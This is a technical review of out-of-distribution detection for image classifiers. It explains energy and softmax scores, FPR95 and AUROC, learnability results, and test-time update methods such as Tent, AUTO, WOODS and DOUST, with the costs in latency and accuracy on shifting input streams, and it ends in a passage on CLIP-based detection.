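# Updating model weights at inference to detect out-of-distribution inputs: added latency and lost accuracy on changing input streams

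## What out-of-distribution detection is and why a detector might learn while in use

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing, while a classifier is in use, inputs that belong to none of its training classes. A network trained to tell cars, buses and trucks apart must put every picture into one of those three classes. Given a tram, it will probably answer "bus", perhaps with high confidence. An OOD detector decides whether to accept that answer. It should reject all OOD inputs, while inputs from the training classes, called in-distribution (ID), should get the right class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Their simple method was still the general-purpose baseline five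 years later.

With most detectors, engineers train the classifier, choose a rule for rejecting inputs, and then change neither. Other detectors keep learning from the unlabeled inputs they receive in use, with the same kind of weight update used in training. Each update delays the network's answers, and an update based on a wrong guess can make the network less accurate on the classes it was trained to recognize, particularly when the inputs change over time.

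### Two scores

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, one per class, called logits. Write f_i(x) for the logit of class i on input x. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p_i. Hendrycks and Gimpel used that largest value, the maximum softmax probability, as an OOD score, with higher values meaning the input is more likely to be ID. It is a poor measure of confidence in the everyday sense. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit a probability of 91%. The score is still useful for ranking inputs, because real digits tend to score higher than noise.

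Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that skips the softmax:

energy score(x) = T · log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

Here T is a constant called the temperature, often 1. The score is the negative of the energy, so that ID inputs score higher. Suppose one picture has the logits 9, 2 and 1, and another has 4, −3 and −4, which are the same numbers less 5. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both pictures get a maximum softmax probability of 99.9%, but their energy scores are 9.0 and 4.0. At T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score, so the overall height of the logits cancels out. That height is useful for detecting OOD inputs because training tends to raise it for ID inputs. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images with softmax scores of 1.0 (ID) and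 0.99 (OOD) and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

### Thresholds and metrics

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and rejects every input that falls below it. The usual practice is to look only at ID inputs and place the threshold so that 95% of them pass. Suppose 20 ID pictures have these energy scores:

4.1, 5.6, 6.2, 6.8, 7.1, 7.4, 7.7, 8.0, 8.3, 8.5, 8.8, 9.0, 9.3, 9.6, 9.9, 10.2, 10.6, 11.0, 11.5, 12.1

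and five OOD pictures have 2.9, 3.8, 4.9, 6.5 and 7.9. A threshold of 5.6 accepts 19 of the 20 ID pictures, or 95%. It also lets through the OOD pictures at 6.5 and 7.9. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at this setting, here two in five, or 40%. Lower is better.

AUROC needs no threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one ID and one OOD picture, in which the ID picture has the higher score. Here, 20 ID pictures and 5 OOD pictures make 100 pairs. The OOD pictures at 2.9 and 3.8 score below all 20 ID pictures, the one at 4.9 below 19, the one at 6.5 below 17 and the one at 7.9 below 13. That makes 89 pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Scores drawn at random would give 50%.

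ID accuracy is the share of ID pictures for which the classifier predicts the right class, so 18 correct out of 20 gives 90%. Some evaluations also count a wrongly rejected ID picture as an error, which lowers the figure to 85% if the picture at 4.1 was one of the 18. If the network's weights are fixed, changing the score or threshold cannot change the predicted classes, so ID accuracy in the first sense stays the same, but updating the weights can change it.

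The percentage of correct accept-or-reject decisions can mislead when one group is much larger than the other, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. If 5% of the inputs are OOD, a detector that never rejects anything is right 95% of the time. FPR95 and AUROC avoid this problem, but they can rank two detectors differently. Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against six sets of OOD images. Switching from softmax to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On photographs of house numbers, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% while AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%.

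### New classes, changed conditions and mixed streams

A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not which classes they belong to. A bus in fog is still a bus, for example, so the model should keep classifying it. Researchers differ on whether such inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) lists novel driving conditions and differences in hospital protocol among its examples of OOD data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines OOD data as data whose labels are absent from training, which makes the foggy bus in-distribution.

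Continual learning, which studies models that learn from a series of tasks, makes the same division under other names. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain-incremental learning, where the labels stay fixed and the inputs shift, from class-incremental learning, where new classes appear. Shifted inputs and new classes are hard for a detector to separate. For example, fog tends to lower the logits for buses, which pushes their scores down into the same range as those of the trams.

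In use, ID and OOD inputs arrive together. The standard model is a mixture,

P_stream = k · P_ID + (1 − k) · P_OOD

in which k is the share of ID inputs. Fang and colleagues treat this share as unknown, as it would be in practice. FPR95 and AUROC do not depend on k, because each OOD and ID group enters them separately. The consequences of a threshold do. Take the toy detector from above, which accepts 95% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, and send it 1,000 inputs:

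| ID share k | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs rejected | ID share of all rejected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 300 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 45 | 60 | 43% |
| 0.99 | about 50 | 6 | 89% |

The share of OOD inputs in the stream matters a great deal for methods that learn from their own rejections, because they treat each rejection as a pseudo-label, a guess that stands in for the true label. With the same detector and the same FPR95, the pseudo-label "OOD" is nearly always right when half the stream is OOD and nearly always wrong when one input in a hundred is. Tests that mix ID and OOD inputs equally therefore make these methods look better than they would on streams where OOD inputs are rare. Gupta and colleagues criticize an earlier benchmark in their field for using this ratio, which they consider inflated compared with the real world.

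Other properties of an input stream can change besides the OOD share k. For a camera over a road junction, dusk and rain change the conditions, and the class mix shifts from trucks before dawn to cars at rush hour. The OOD inputs may be trams for months and then horses on the day of a parade, when the OOD share also jumps. A stream in which any of these properties varies is non-stationary. Updates made for one stretch of it may be wrong for the next, and they can also overwrite what the network learned in training, which is known as forgetting. Gupta and colleagues describe this as a tension between plasticity, the ability to take in new information, and stability, the preservation of the old. The continual learning methods they review train on labeled examples, while a classifier that updates itself in use faces the same tension without labels.

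### Why ID data leave a gap

Another option is to include some outliers in training. Liu and colleagues did this with a diverse set of images scraped from the web, after removing those that also appear in their ID data. They fine-tuned the network to give the outliers low energy scores, and average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. Anyone who can guess the likely outliers should probably try this before considering updates in use. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that the OOD inputs that turn up in use can lie arbitrarily far from the ones chosen or synthesized for training.

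Zhang and colleagues illustrate the drawback of a fixed rule with two bell curves. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 1/2. The system rejects values above a cutoff as OOD. A cutoff of 1.96, chosen from the ID curve alone, wrongly accepts nearly half of the OOD inputs. If the system could estimate the OOD curve from inputs it had already rejected, it could move the cutoff to 1.35 and classify 91% of ID and 90% of OOD inputs correctly. Zhang and colleagues say this move lowers the share of ID inputs accepted by 4 percentage points, but the drop is closer to 6, because a one-sided cutoff at 1.96 accepts 97.5% of ID inputs, not 95%.

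The example is a fair argument for adapting, but the best cut also depends on the share of inputs that are OOD. With the same two curves, the cut that minimizes total errors is about 1.17 when half the inputs are OOD and about 1.79 when a tenth are. A system that tuned its cut during the parade would have to move it back afterwards.

There is also a theoretical reason to want more than ID data. Fang and colleagues asked whether any algorithm can learn OOD detection from ID examples alone. In their setting an algorithm A receives a sample S of n labeled ID inputs. It returns a function h from a set H fixed in advance, for instance all the functions that a given network can compute. The function h assigns each input either to one of the K classes or to an extra class, "OOD". Its risk R_D(h) is its expected loss on a mixed stream D. Detection is learnable over a collection of possible streams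 if a single algorithm satisfies, for every stream D in the collection,

E[ R_D(A(S)) − inf R_D(h) ] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

and "inf" stands for the lowest risk that any h in H can approach. In words: with enough ID data, the algorithm must come close to the best detector available in H, whatever OOD distribution turns up.

If the collection contains all possible streams, no algorithm can do this when H offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The difficulty arises in regions where both ID and OOD inputs occur. Let α be the OOD share, 1 − k. The algorithm gets no OOD inputs to learn from, so its output cannot depend on α. Its risk is (1 − α) times its ID risk plus α times its OOD risk, which is a straight line when plotted against α. When ID and OOD inputs overlap, the line for the lowest attainable risk bends, because the best rule for the overlapping region switches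 from accepting to rejecting as OOD inputs become more common. The algorithm's risk therefore cannot match the lowest attainable risk at every α.

Fang and colleagues prove that learning remains impossible even without overlap if H has finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is), can reject any given point, and places no limit on how many points a function may accept. This result covers ordinary fully connected networks unless the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives similar impossibility results for AUROC, so switching to that metric does not avoid the problem.

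The theorems show that no algorithm can succeed on all data sets without further assumptions. Detection may still succeed on a particular data set, and some assumptions are provably enough. With a limited number of ID distributions and bounded inputs, detection is learnable exactly when H contains, for each ID distribution, one function that is nearly optimal on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. A guaranteed minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs also helps, given a suitable H.

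Garov and Chaudhuri reach an even more hopeful conclusion by relaxing the definition so that the number of examples needed may vary with the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between the ID and OOD distributions is not enough, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. A fixed gap between them is enough, and so is a lack of overlap combined with a sufficiently smooth density on either the ID or the OOD side. Practical detectors may work as well as they do because real images often meet conditions like these. The main concern is near cases, where unknown classes resemble known ones.

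This gives methods a reason to learn in use, but doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. An unlabeled stream holds information that the algorithm in the theorem lacks, but extracting it requires some idea of which inputs are OOD, which is the problem the detector is meant to solve. Fang and colleagues mention PQ learning, a separate body of theory in which the algorithm may use test inputs, but the guarantees it aims for assume that H contains a function with zero risk.

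### Three ways to spend time at inference

To answer a single input, a network performs a forward pass: each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, applies a simple function and hands the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces the logits. Learning takes two further steps. Someone defines a loss, a number that is small when the output is as desired. A backward pass, or backpropagation, then works from the loss back through the layers and computes, by the chain rule of calculus, how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. The weight update moves every trainable weight a little way against its gradient:

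new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a weight of 2.0, a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1.95. The backward pass requires additional arithmetic and uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which have to stay in memory until then.

A detector can use a backward pass without learning anything. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, computes the gradient with respect to the input's pixels and leaves the weights out of it. As Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, summarize the method, it shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the largest class probability:

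x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_c p_c(x))

A further forward pass on x′ gives the score, which is the maximum softmax probability computed with a temperature T. The nudge is meant to raise the scores of ID inputs more than those of OOD inputs. GradNorm, by Huang, Geng and Li (2021), does take gradients with respect to weights. Its loss measures how far the softmax output is from equal probabilities for all classes, and the score is the size of the resulting gradient, which is typically larger for ID inputs. Both methods add latency, but they discard the gradient after use and leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot cause forgetting.

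Test-time updates change the weights used for later inputs, so the results depend on the order of the stream, and the effects of a bad update can persist. AUTO works this way, updating the classifier on inputs it flags as possibly OOD.

A detector can also adapt without gradients, by changing stored statistics. Zhang and colleagues keep a memory of feature vectors, the internal numbers from which a network computes its logits, and score an input by its distance to the nearest vectors in the memory. Inputs that look clearly ID or clearly OOD join the memory, which moves the boundary between accepting and rejecting. The network's weights stay fixed, so its predicted class for a given image does too, but a memory filled with wrong guesses can still make the rejections less accurate. They avoid gradients partly because OOD inputs are usually scarce in practice, which can make gradient updates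 unstable.

### Tent, and what it does to a tram

Test-time updates came to OOD detection from test-time adaptation, a line of work on covariate shift. Its best-known method is Tent, by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021). Tent changes only the batch normalization layers, which many image networks contain. For each channel of internal numbers, such a layer subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. This keeps the numbers in a range that suits the next layer. In ordinary use, the mean and standard deviation are averages stored during training, which no longer fit when the images are foggy. Tent replaces them with those of the current batch of inputs, then adjusts γ and β by backpropagation.

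With no labels to hand, the loss is the entropy of the network's own predictions:

H(p) = − Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one class dominates. It is about 0.90 for the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and about 0.38 for 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Minimizing entropy therefore pushes the network towards more confident answers. This can work under covariate shift because the top prediction is often correct but has low confidence. In the foggy bus example, the probability of "bus" rises from 60% to 90%. The network's answers for a batch come from the forward pass, before γ and β are adjusted, so the new values first apply to the next batch.

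Test-time adaptation methods of this kind assume the same classes in training and in use, as Zhang and colleagues note, so the procedure doesn't account for an input that belongs to none of them. If the model gives a tram a 60% probability of being a bus, entropy minimization raises that probability, as it would for a real bus. Since this is the maximum softmax probability, a picture that the threshold would have rejected moves towards acceptance. Every input passes through the same γ and β, so adjusting them for the tram also changes the outputs for cars, buses and trucks.

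## Updating the classifier on suspected outliers

A better update for the tram would lower the network's confidence in the label "bus". Adaptive Outlier Optimization (AUTO), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes updates of this kind. They also introduced the name "test-time OOD detection" for learning from real OOD inputs as they arrive, and found that Tent makes detection worse in this setting. When they mixed OOD images into a stream from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Tent's updates raised FPR95 from 83.5% to 86.3% and cut AUROC from 74.3% to 68.3%.

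AUTO processes one input at a time and estimates whether it is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). It stores inputs that appear clearly ID in a small memory and updates the model's weights when it encounters a suspected outlier. Yang and colleagues revised their paper in May 2025, but all AUTO figures here are from the 2023 version.

### Sorting the inputs

Before deployment, AUTO runs training images through the network and records the maximum softmax probability of each. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores give two cut-offs, which Yang and colleagues call margins. With their usual settings for ResNets, a common family of image networks, these are:

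m_in = μ

m_out = μ − 3σ

AUTO gives an input the pseudo-label "ID" if it scores above m_in and "OOD" if it scores below m_out, and learns nothing from inputs in between. These margins only determine which inputs the network learns from. Users accept or reject inputs with a separate threshold, which they can apply to a different score, such as the energy score.

For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, μ was 0.9977 and σ was 0.0111, so m_out starts at about 0.964. An image that the network assigns to a class with 96% probability is therefore a suspected outlier. This threshold is strict because the margins come from training images, about which the network had become almost certain. It still got 22% of the CIFAR-100 test images wrong, so many genuine ID images in the stream will probably fall below m_out too.

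The training scores only supply the starting values. AUTO moves the outlier margin during use, which makes sense because each update changes the scores that are compared with the margin. The paper's pseudocode omits this step and treats both margins as constants. The starting values don't need much data. FPR95 on Places365, a set of scene photographs, was 47.0% with 100 training images and 46.3% with all 50,000.

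The effect of the margins depends on the network. On the ResNet-34, moving the starting outlier margin from μ to μ − 3σ made almost no difference to FPR95 on pictures of textures, which stayed near 18%. On a Vision Transformer, which has a different architecture and was trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, the same change raised FPR95 from 27.7% to 53.1%. Yang and colleagues therefore set both margins to μ for that network. They chose each model's settings by testing on OOD images, for example using textures to choose the margins for a stream that would contain house numbers. Someone deploying AUTO would also need stand-in OOD images, and the Transformer result suggests that a poor choice could raise FPR95 considerably.

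### One update, step by step

Once an input x falls below the outlier margin, AUTO computes a loss with three parts. The first is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and a uniform target, in which each of the K classes has probability 1/K:

L_OOD = − (1/K) Σ_i log p_i(x)

This loss is smallest when the network assigns equal probability to all K classes. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class i is p_i − 1/K, so gradient descent lowers the logits of classes with probability above 1/K and raises the logits of those below it.

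Given a tram, the network for cars, buses and trucks might output logits of 2 for "bus" and 0 for the other two classes. The softmax probabilities are then about 0.79 for "bus" and 0.11 for each of the others. Subtracting 1/3 from each gives a gradient of about 0.45 for "bus" and −0.23 for the others. If the logits were the trainable numbers and the learning rate were 1, one step against the gradient would change them to 1.55, 0.23 and 0.23, and the probability of "bus" would fall from 79% to 65%. A second step would lower it to 54%. The energy score would also fall, from 2.24 to 1.97 and then to 1.85. One step of Tent's entropy minimization on the original logits would instead raise the probability of "bus" to 86%.

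In a real network the logits are outputs, so backpropagation carries this gradient back to the weights that produced them. The network uses the same weights for every other picture, so an update that only flattened predictions would flatten them for buses too. The second part of the loss counteracts this.

AUTO's memory holds one image per class, taken from the training set at first. When an input scores above m_in, it replaces the stored image of the class that the network predicts for it. Call the stored image for class c x_c. The second loss asks the network to keep recognizing these images:

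L_ID = − Σ_c log p_c(x_c)

Suppose the stored bus also has logits of 2, 0 and 0. Its gradient is about (−0.21, 0.11, 0.11), which raises the "bus" logit, while the tram's gradient lowers it. If the network could not distinguish the two pictures, the two losses would balance at probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for both, so each picture would have a lower "bus" probability than before. The method works much better when the update can change the features that reach the final layer, so that they become different for trams and buses.

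The labels in memory may be wrong. A tram that the network classifies as a bus with 99.9% probability would enter the memory as the example of a bus, and later updates would train the network to classify trams as buses. A fixed memory of class averages from the training set avoids this, and cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 slightly, from 13.29% to 13.21%. Yang and colleagues still preferred the memory that refreshes itself, because suitable training data may be scarce.

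The third part of the loss deals with suspected outliers whose predicted class changes. AUTO keeps a frozen copy of the original network. Let a be the class that the current network predicts for x, and b the class that the frozen copy predicts. If a and b are the same, this part is zero. Otherwise,

L_SC = p_a(x) − p_b(x) + 0.2

with both probabilities taken from the current network. If the frozen copy predicts "bus" and the updated network gives "truck" 40% and "bus" 35%, minimizing L_SC lowers "truck" and raises "bus" until the two networks agree again. This is mainly useful when the suspected outlier was an ID image after all. The network has become less confident about it, but it should still give the right class. The 0.2 is a constant, so in the published pseudocode it cannot affect the gradient, although Yang and colleagues report that making it too large does harm.

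The full loss is

L = L_OOD + L_ID + 0.1 · L_SC

AUTO takes two gradient steps for each suspected outlier. It updates only the last of the network's four blocks of feature layers, the one just before the final layer. In the pseudocode, each step uses the entire memory, so on CIFAR-100 it processes 100 stored images along with the suspected outlier.

Both choices came out of experiments. On Places365, one step per suspected outlier gave an FPR95 of 51.3%, two steps 47.5% and five steps 45.8%, so most of the benefit comes from the first step. The choice of weights made a much larger difference, as these averages over six OOD sets show:

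| Weights that AUTO updates | Average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| None | 83.5% |
| First feature block | 77.7% |
| Third feature block | 35.2% |
| Last feature block | 11.9% |
| Batch normalization layers | 20.2% |
| Final layer | 80.0% |
| All weights | 35.5% |

Updating the final layer alone barely helps, probably because it can only recombine features that don't clearly separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. Updating all the layers works worse than updating only the last block and takes more than three times as long.

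### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

For their main tests, Yang and colleagues mixed the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images with one of six OOD sets at a time: house numbers, textures, Places365 and three other collections of scenes. Most of these sets contained 10,000 images, so ID and OOD images were about equally common. With a ResNet-34, average FPR95 fell from 83.53% to 11.85% and AUROC rose from 74.3% to 97.4%.

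The 83.53% FPR95 was computed with the maximum softmax probability and the 11.85% with the energy score. The drop is nearly as large when the same score is used for both figures, from 83.53% to 13.29% with softmax and from 82.65% to 11.85% with energy.

The error rates behind this average varied widely between OOD sets. AUTO wrongly accepted only about 1% of house numbers, but 18% of textures and, even after learning from the outliers, 46% of Places365 images. House numbers look nothing like most of CIFAR-100, while scene photographs are closer to it because they may well contain the trees, roads and buildings that also appear in ID images.

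On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a ResNet-50, AUTO lowered average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 64.74% to 13.47%. The higher figure is again for maximum softmax probability, a weak baseline by 2023. The best detector with fixed weights, which combined the methods DICE and ReAct, reached 28.57%. AUTO roughly halved that rate, a smaller gain than the drop from 64.74%. On textures, AUTO's 19.1% was worse than the 11.3% of a fixed detector that measures distances to the nearest training features. On the Vision Transformer, AUTO averaged 19.5%, compared with 37.4% for the best other method.

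Classification accuracy changed little in these tests, rising 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and falling 2.7 points on ImageNet with the ResNet-50.

Training on outliers beforehand can still be the better choice. On CIFAR-10, the energy fine-tuning of Liu and colleagues reached an average FPR95 of 2.9%, compared with 6.5% for AUTO. On CIFAR-100, AUTO did better, with 11.9% compared with 53.0% for fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by running AUTO on a network trained with Outlier Exposure, a 2019 method that trains a network to make uniform predictions on auxiliary outliers. FPR95 on Places365 fell from 63.4% to 51.0%, slightly better than the 52.4% for AUTO alone.

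A real stream is unlikely to contain only one sort of outlier, so another test mixed Places365 images with house numbers. AUTO did clearly better than the maximum softmax probability and Outlier Exposure, with an FPR95 of 42.2% against their 82.7% and 74.4%. But AUTO's FPR95 averaged only 24% when the two sets were tested separately.

It is unclear how much of AUTO's drop comes from the mixing, because Yang and colleagues must have used a differently trained network or different settings for the mixed test. Outlier Exposure doesn't update its weights at inference, so its FPR95 on a mixture must lie between its values on the two parts. In the main tests those were 44.6% for house numbers and 63.4% for Places365, but in the mixed test its FPR95 was 74.4%. The ranking of the methods within the mixed test is still informative.

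AUTO has a more serious weakness when input conditions change. Yang and colleagues tested it on Places365 images, which are outliers, mixed with CIFAR-100-C, which contains CIFAR-100 images corrupted by noise, blur, fog and similar effects. The corruption is a covariate shift, so the detector should still accept the CIFAR-100-C images. Instead, AUTO rated nearly all of the outliers as more in-distribution than nearly all of the corrupted ID images. Its AUROC was 3.2%, far below chance, and its FPR95 was 100%. The frozen network's AUROC was 54.3%, close to chance. AUTO probably does worse because corruption lowers the scores of ID images, which AUTO then treats as outliers, and each update lowers their scores further.

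### How the results depend on the share of outliers

All of AUTO's learning signal comes from suspected outliers, so its results should depend on how many real ones the stream contains. Yang and colleagues varied the OOD share for two of the CIFAR-100 tests:

| OOD share of the stream | FPR95 on textures | FPR95 on Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.6% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 77.8% |
| 30% | 23.1% | 52.9% |
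| 50% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 16.5% | 46.3% |
| 90% | 23.5% | 42.1% |

A fixed detector has the same FPR95 whatever the share of outliers, so the first row is a baseline for all the others. On Places365, the updates lower FPR95 by 34 points when half the inputs are outliers, but by less than 4 points when one in ten is. Every update still takes time in both cases. The tests don't cover shares below 10%, and in many uses outliers would be much rarer than that.

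Two explanations are plausible, and they imply different results on long streams. Yang and colleagues point out that a higher OOD share gives the model more outliers to learn from. If that is the only cause, a stream with few outliers just needs more time. FPR95 over a whole stream also includes the early outliers, which arrive before the network has learned much and affect the score more in a short stream. Alternatively, wrong pseudo-labels may be the cause. They make up a larger proportion of the suspected outliers when real ones are rare, and a longer stream will not change that.

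The ImageNet results at least partly support the first explanation. In those tests the stream had 50,000 ID images and at most 10,000 outliers, so outliers made up at most 17% of it, and only 10% in the textures test. AUTO still cut FPR95 on textures from 66.2% to 19.1%. The CIFAR-100 table also includes a 10% share, but with 10,000 CIFAR-100 images that would be about 1,100 outliers, compared with 5,640 in the ImageNet textures test. The networks and ID classes also differ, so a clean comparison would require an experiment that holds the share at 10% and lengthens the stream.

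More outliers can also make detection worse. On textures, FPR95 rose from 16.5% to 23.5% when the share of outliers increased from 70% to 90%. Yang and colleagues attribute such reversals to outliers being stored in the memory of ID images. When few ID images arrive, a wrong entry also stays there longer before a real image of that class replaces it.

An appendix to the paper conflicts with the table. It gives average FPR95 over all six OOD sets as 13.3% at an equal mix and 13.1% with 90% ID inputs, which would mean that the mix hardly matters. But the table's figures of 44.9% for textures and 77.8% for Places365 would put the six-set average above 20% even with perfect detection on the other four, so the two results cannot come from the same setup. The table seems more trustworthy because it covers five shares, its values change fairly smoothly across them, and it comes within about a point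 of the main results at an equal mix.

### Learning before use, or from the whole test set

A system can learn from unlabeled inputs without changing the network while it is answering. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) proposed WOODS in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. WOODS collects the inputs that a deployed classifier receives, trains on them offline and then deploys the improved network. The collected inputs, which they call "wild data", are a mixture of ID and OOD inputs and need no labels.

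AUTO assigns an estimated label to each input, which WOODS avoids by training on the mixture of wild inputs as a whole. This training searches for weights that make the detector accept as few of the wild inputs as possible, provided that the detector rejects at most a share α of the labeled ID training data and classification error on those data stays below τ.

This works because the share of wild inputs that a detector accepts is

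(1 − π) · (share of ID accepted) + π · (share of OOD accepted)

where π is the OOD share. Suppose that π is 10% and α is 5%. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs accepts 89.5% of the wild data. It has used up its allowance for rejecting ID inputs, so the only way left to bring the 89.5% down is to reject more OOD inputs. If it accepts 10% of them instead of 40%, the total falls to 86.5%. At no point does the procedure need to know which wild inputs were OOD.

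Neural networks are hard to train under strict limits, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method to turn each limit into a penalty term in the loss. After each pass of training, the algorithm checks the limits and makes the penalty steeper for any that the network still exceeds by more than a small tolerance. AUTO's L_ID also protects the known classes, but its weight is fixed and AUTO doesn't check whether it has succeeded. WOODS can run such a check because it still has the labeled training data.

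WOODS has a mathematical guarantee too, though it depends on π. For a two-class version of the problem and under mild conditions, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the trained detector's loss on OOD inputs exceeds the best attainable loss by no more than

(c/π) · (ε_n + ε_m)

Here c is a constant, n is the number of labeled ID examples and m is the number of wild ones. The terms ε_n and ε_m shrink as the data grow, provided the set of functions the network can represent is not too flexible. Because of the division by π, the bound is ten times looser when 1% of the wild inputs are OOD than when 10% are. If the ε terms shrink with the square root of the number of examples, as is common in such results, making up for that takes a hundred times as much data. The bound is a worst case, and deep networks may do better, but it shows that rare outliers are a problem even for a method that makes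 no pseudo-labels and has all its data before it starts.

On CIFAR-100, WOODS improved average FPR95 by 48.1 points over a strong baseline trained on ID data alone and by 7.4 points over Outlier Exposure. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that repeats the setup, reports that half of the 50,000 CIFAR training images served as labeled data and the other half went into the wild mixture. By default, 10% of the mixture was OOD, a more realistic share than the equal mix in AUTO's main tests. But the OOD part came from the same collection that supplied the outliers for the final test, so a detector tested on images of house numbers, for example, had already trained on such images. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call this the stationary case, and they also study a non-stationary case in which the outliers encountered in deployment come from a different source.

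An equal mix of in-distribution and OOD inputs remains common. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of OOD detectors on photographs of plant diseases, calls the assumptions behind WOODS the most realistic of any method it includes. It assumes that about half the images in its own wild data are OOD.

Yang and colleagues compared AUTO with WOODS on CIFAR-100 and found an average FPR95 of 11.9% for AUTO and 34.9% for WOODS. For each test, they gave WOODS a wild set of up to 5,000 OOD images and about as many ID images, whereas AUTO could learn from as many as 10,000 outliers while it was being scored on them. This difference favors AUTO, but it also fairly reflects what each method can do in practice. WOODS must finish learning before deployment, and when Yang and colleagues later switched to another type of outlier, it did well only on the type it had trained on. But WOODS adds no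 updates during inference, and engineers can test the new weights before releasing them.

*About Test-time training for outlier detection* (Klüttermann and Müller, 2024) presents DOUST, which goes further than AUTO in its use of test data by training on the unlabeled test set itself. The method is transductive, meaning that it receives the inputs it has to judge before it finishes learning and needs to give good answers only for those. This suits a bank that reviews a month of transactions overnight, but not a camera that must judge each vehicle as it passes, because the camera cannot wait for the rest of the test set.

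DOUST is also a plain outlier detector. It separates normal inputs from abnormal ones without classifying the normal ones, so it has no ID accuracy to lose. In the revised version of *Deep Transductive Outlier Detection*, Klüttermann and Müller (2024) report an average AUROC of 89% on ADBench, a large collection of outlier detection tasks, roughly 10% better than 21 competing methods. In the first version, they claimed that DOUST performs nearly as well as a detector trained with labeled outliers if the test set is large enough. In the revision, they add that very low shares of outliers can limit its performance. DOUST uses the entire test set at once and WOODS makes no guesses about individual inputs, so the trouble with rare outliers isn't limited to methods with AUTO's filter or memory.

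### Newer detectors

AUTO established test-time OOD detection as a research topic. In its own 2023 comparison, it beat ELET, an earlier method that trains a detector from scratch at test time. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, the average FPR95 was 17.6% for AUTO and 62.0% for ELET. Several later methods use information from the test stream without updating the weights. *Test Time Linear Out of Distribution Detection* (Fan, 2024) corrects an existing detector's scores using a linear trend that relates them to the network's features. This improved a range of detectors, including some weak ones.

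*OODD* (2025) describes a detector that collects features of likely outliers in a dictionary during use, with no fine-tuning. Before any real outliers arrive, the dictionary holds artificial ones made from ID data. The paper claims a 26.0% improvement in FPR95 over the previous state of the art on CIFAR-100 with "far" outliers, meaning those that differ clearly from the known classes. This result weakens the strongest reason for accepting AUTO's updates in 2023, that no fixed-weight detector in the comparison came close to it on average. It doesn't by itself show whether the dictionary outperforms AUTO, since the previous best method may not have been AUTO and Yang and colleagues used a different benchmark.

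## Training prompts or a small detector while the main model stays frozen

Several newer detectors learn by backpropagation while in use, as AUTO does, but they freeze the main model's weights and train only prompts or a small detector. They build on vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with text.

### Classifying by comparison with text

The main model is usually CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its image encoder turns a picture into a feature vector z, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector t of the same length. Training on a huge collection of captioned images makes the two encoders give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To make a classifier, an engineer writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a bus", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with z. This similarity, cos(z,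 t), is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Such a classifier needs only class names, not labeled pictures. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) here means outside the engineer's list of class names, rather than outside the training data. CLIP has almost certainly seen trams in training, but a tram is OOD if "tram" isn't on the list.

The standard OOD score for CLIP is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022. It is the maximum softmax probability again, with similarities in place of logits:

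MCM(x) = max_k exp(cos(z, t_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(z, t_j)/τ)

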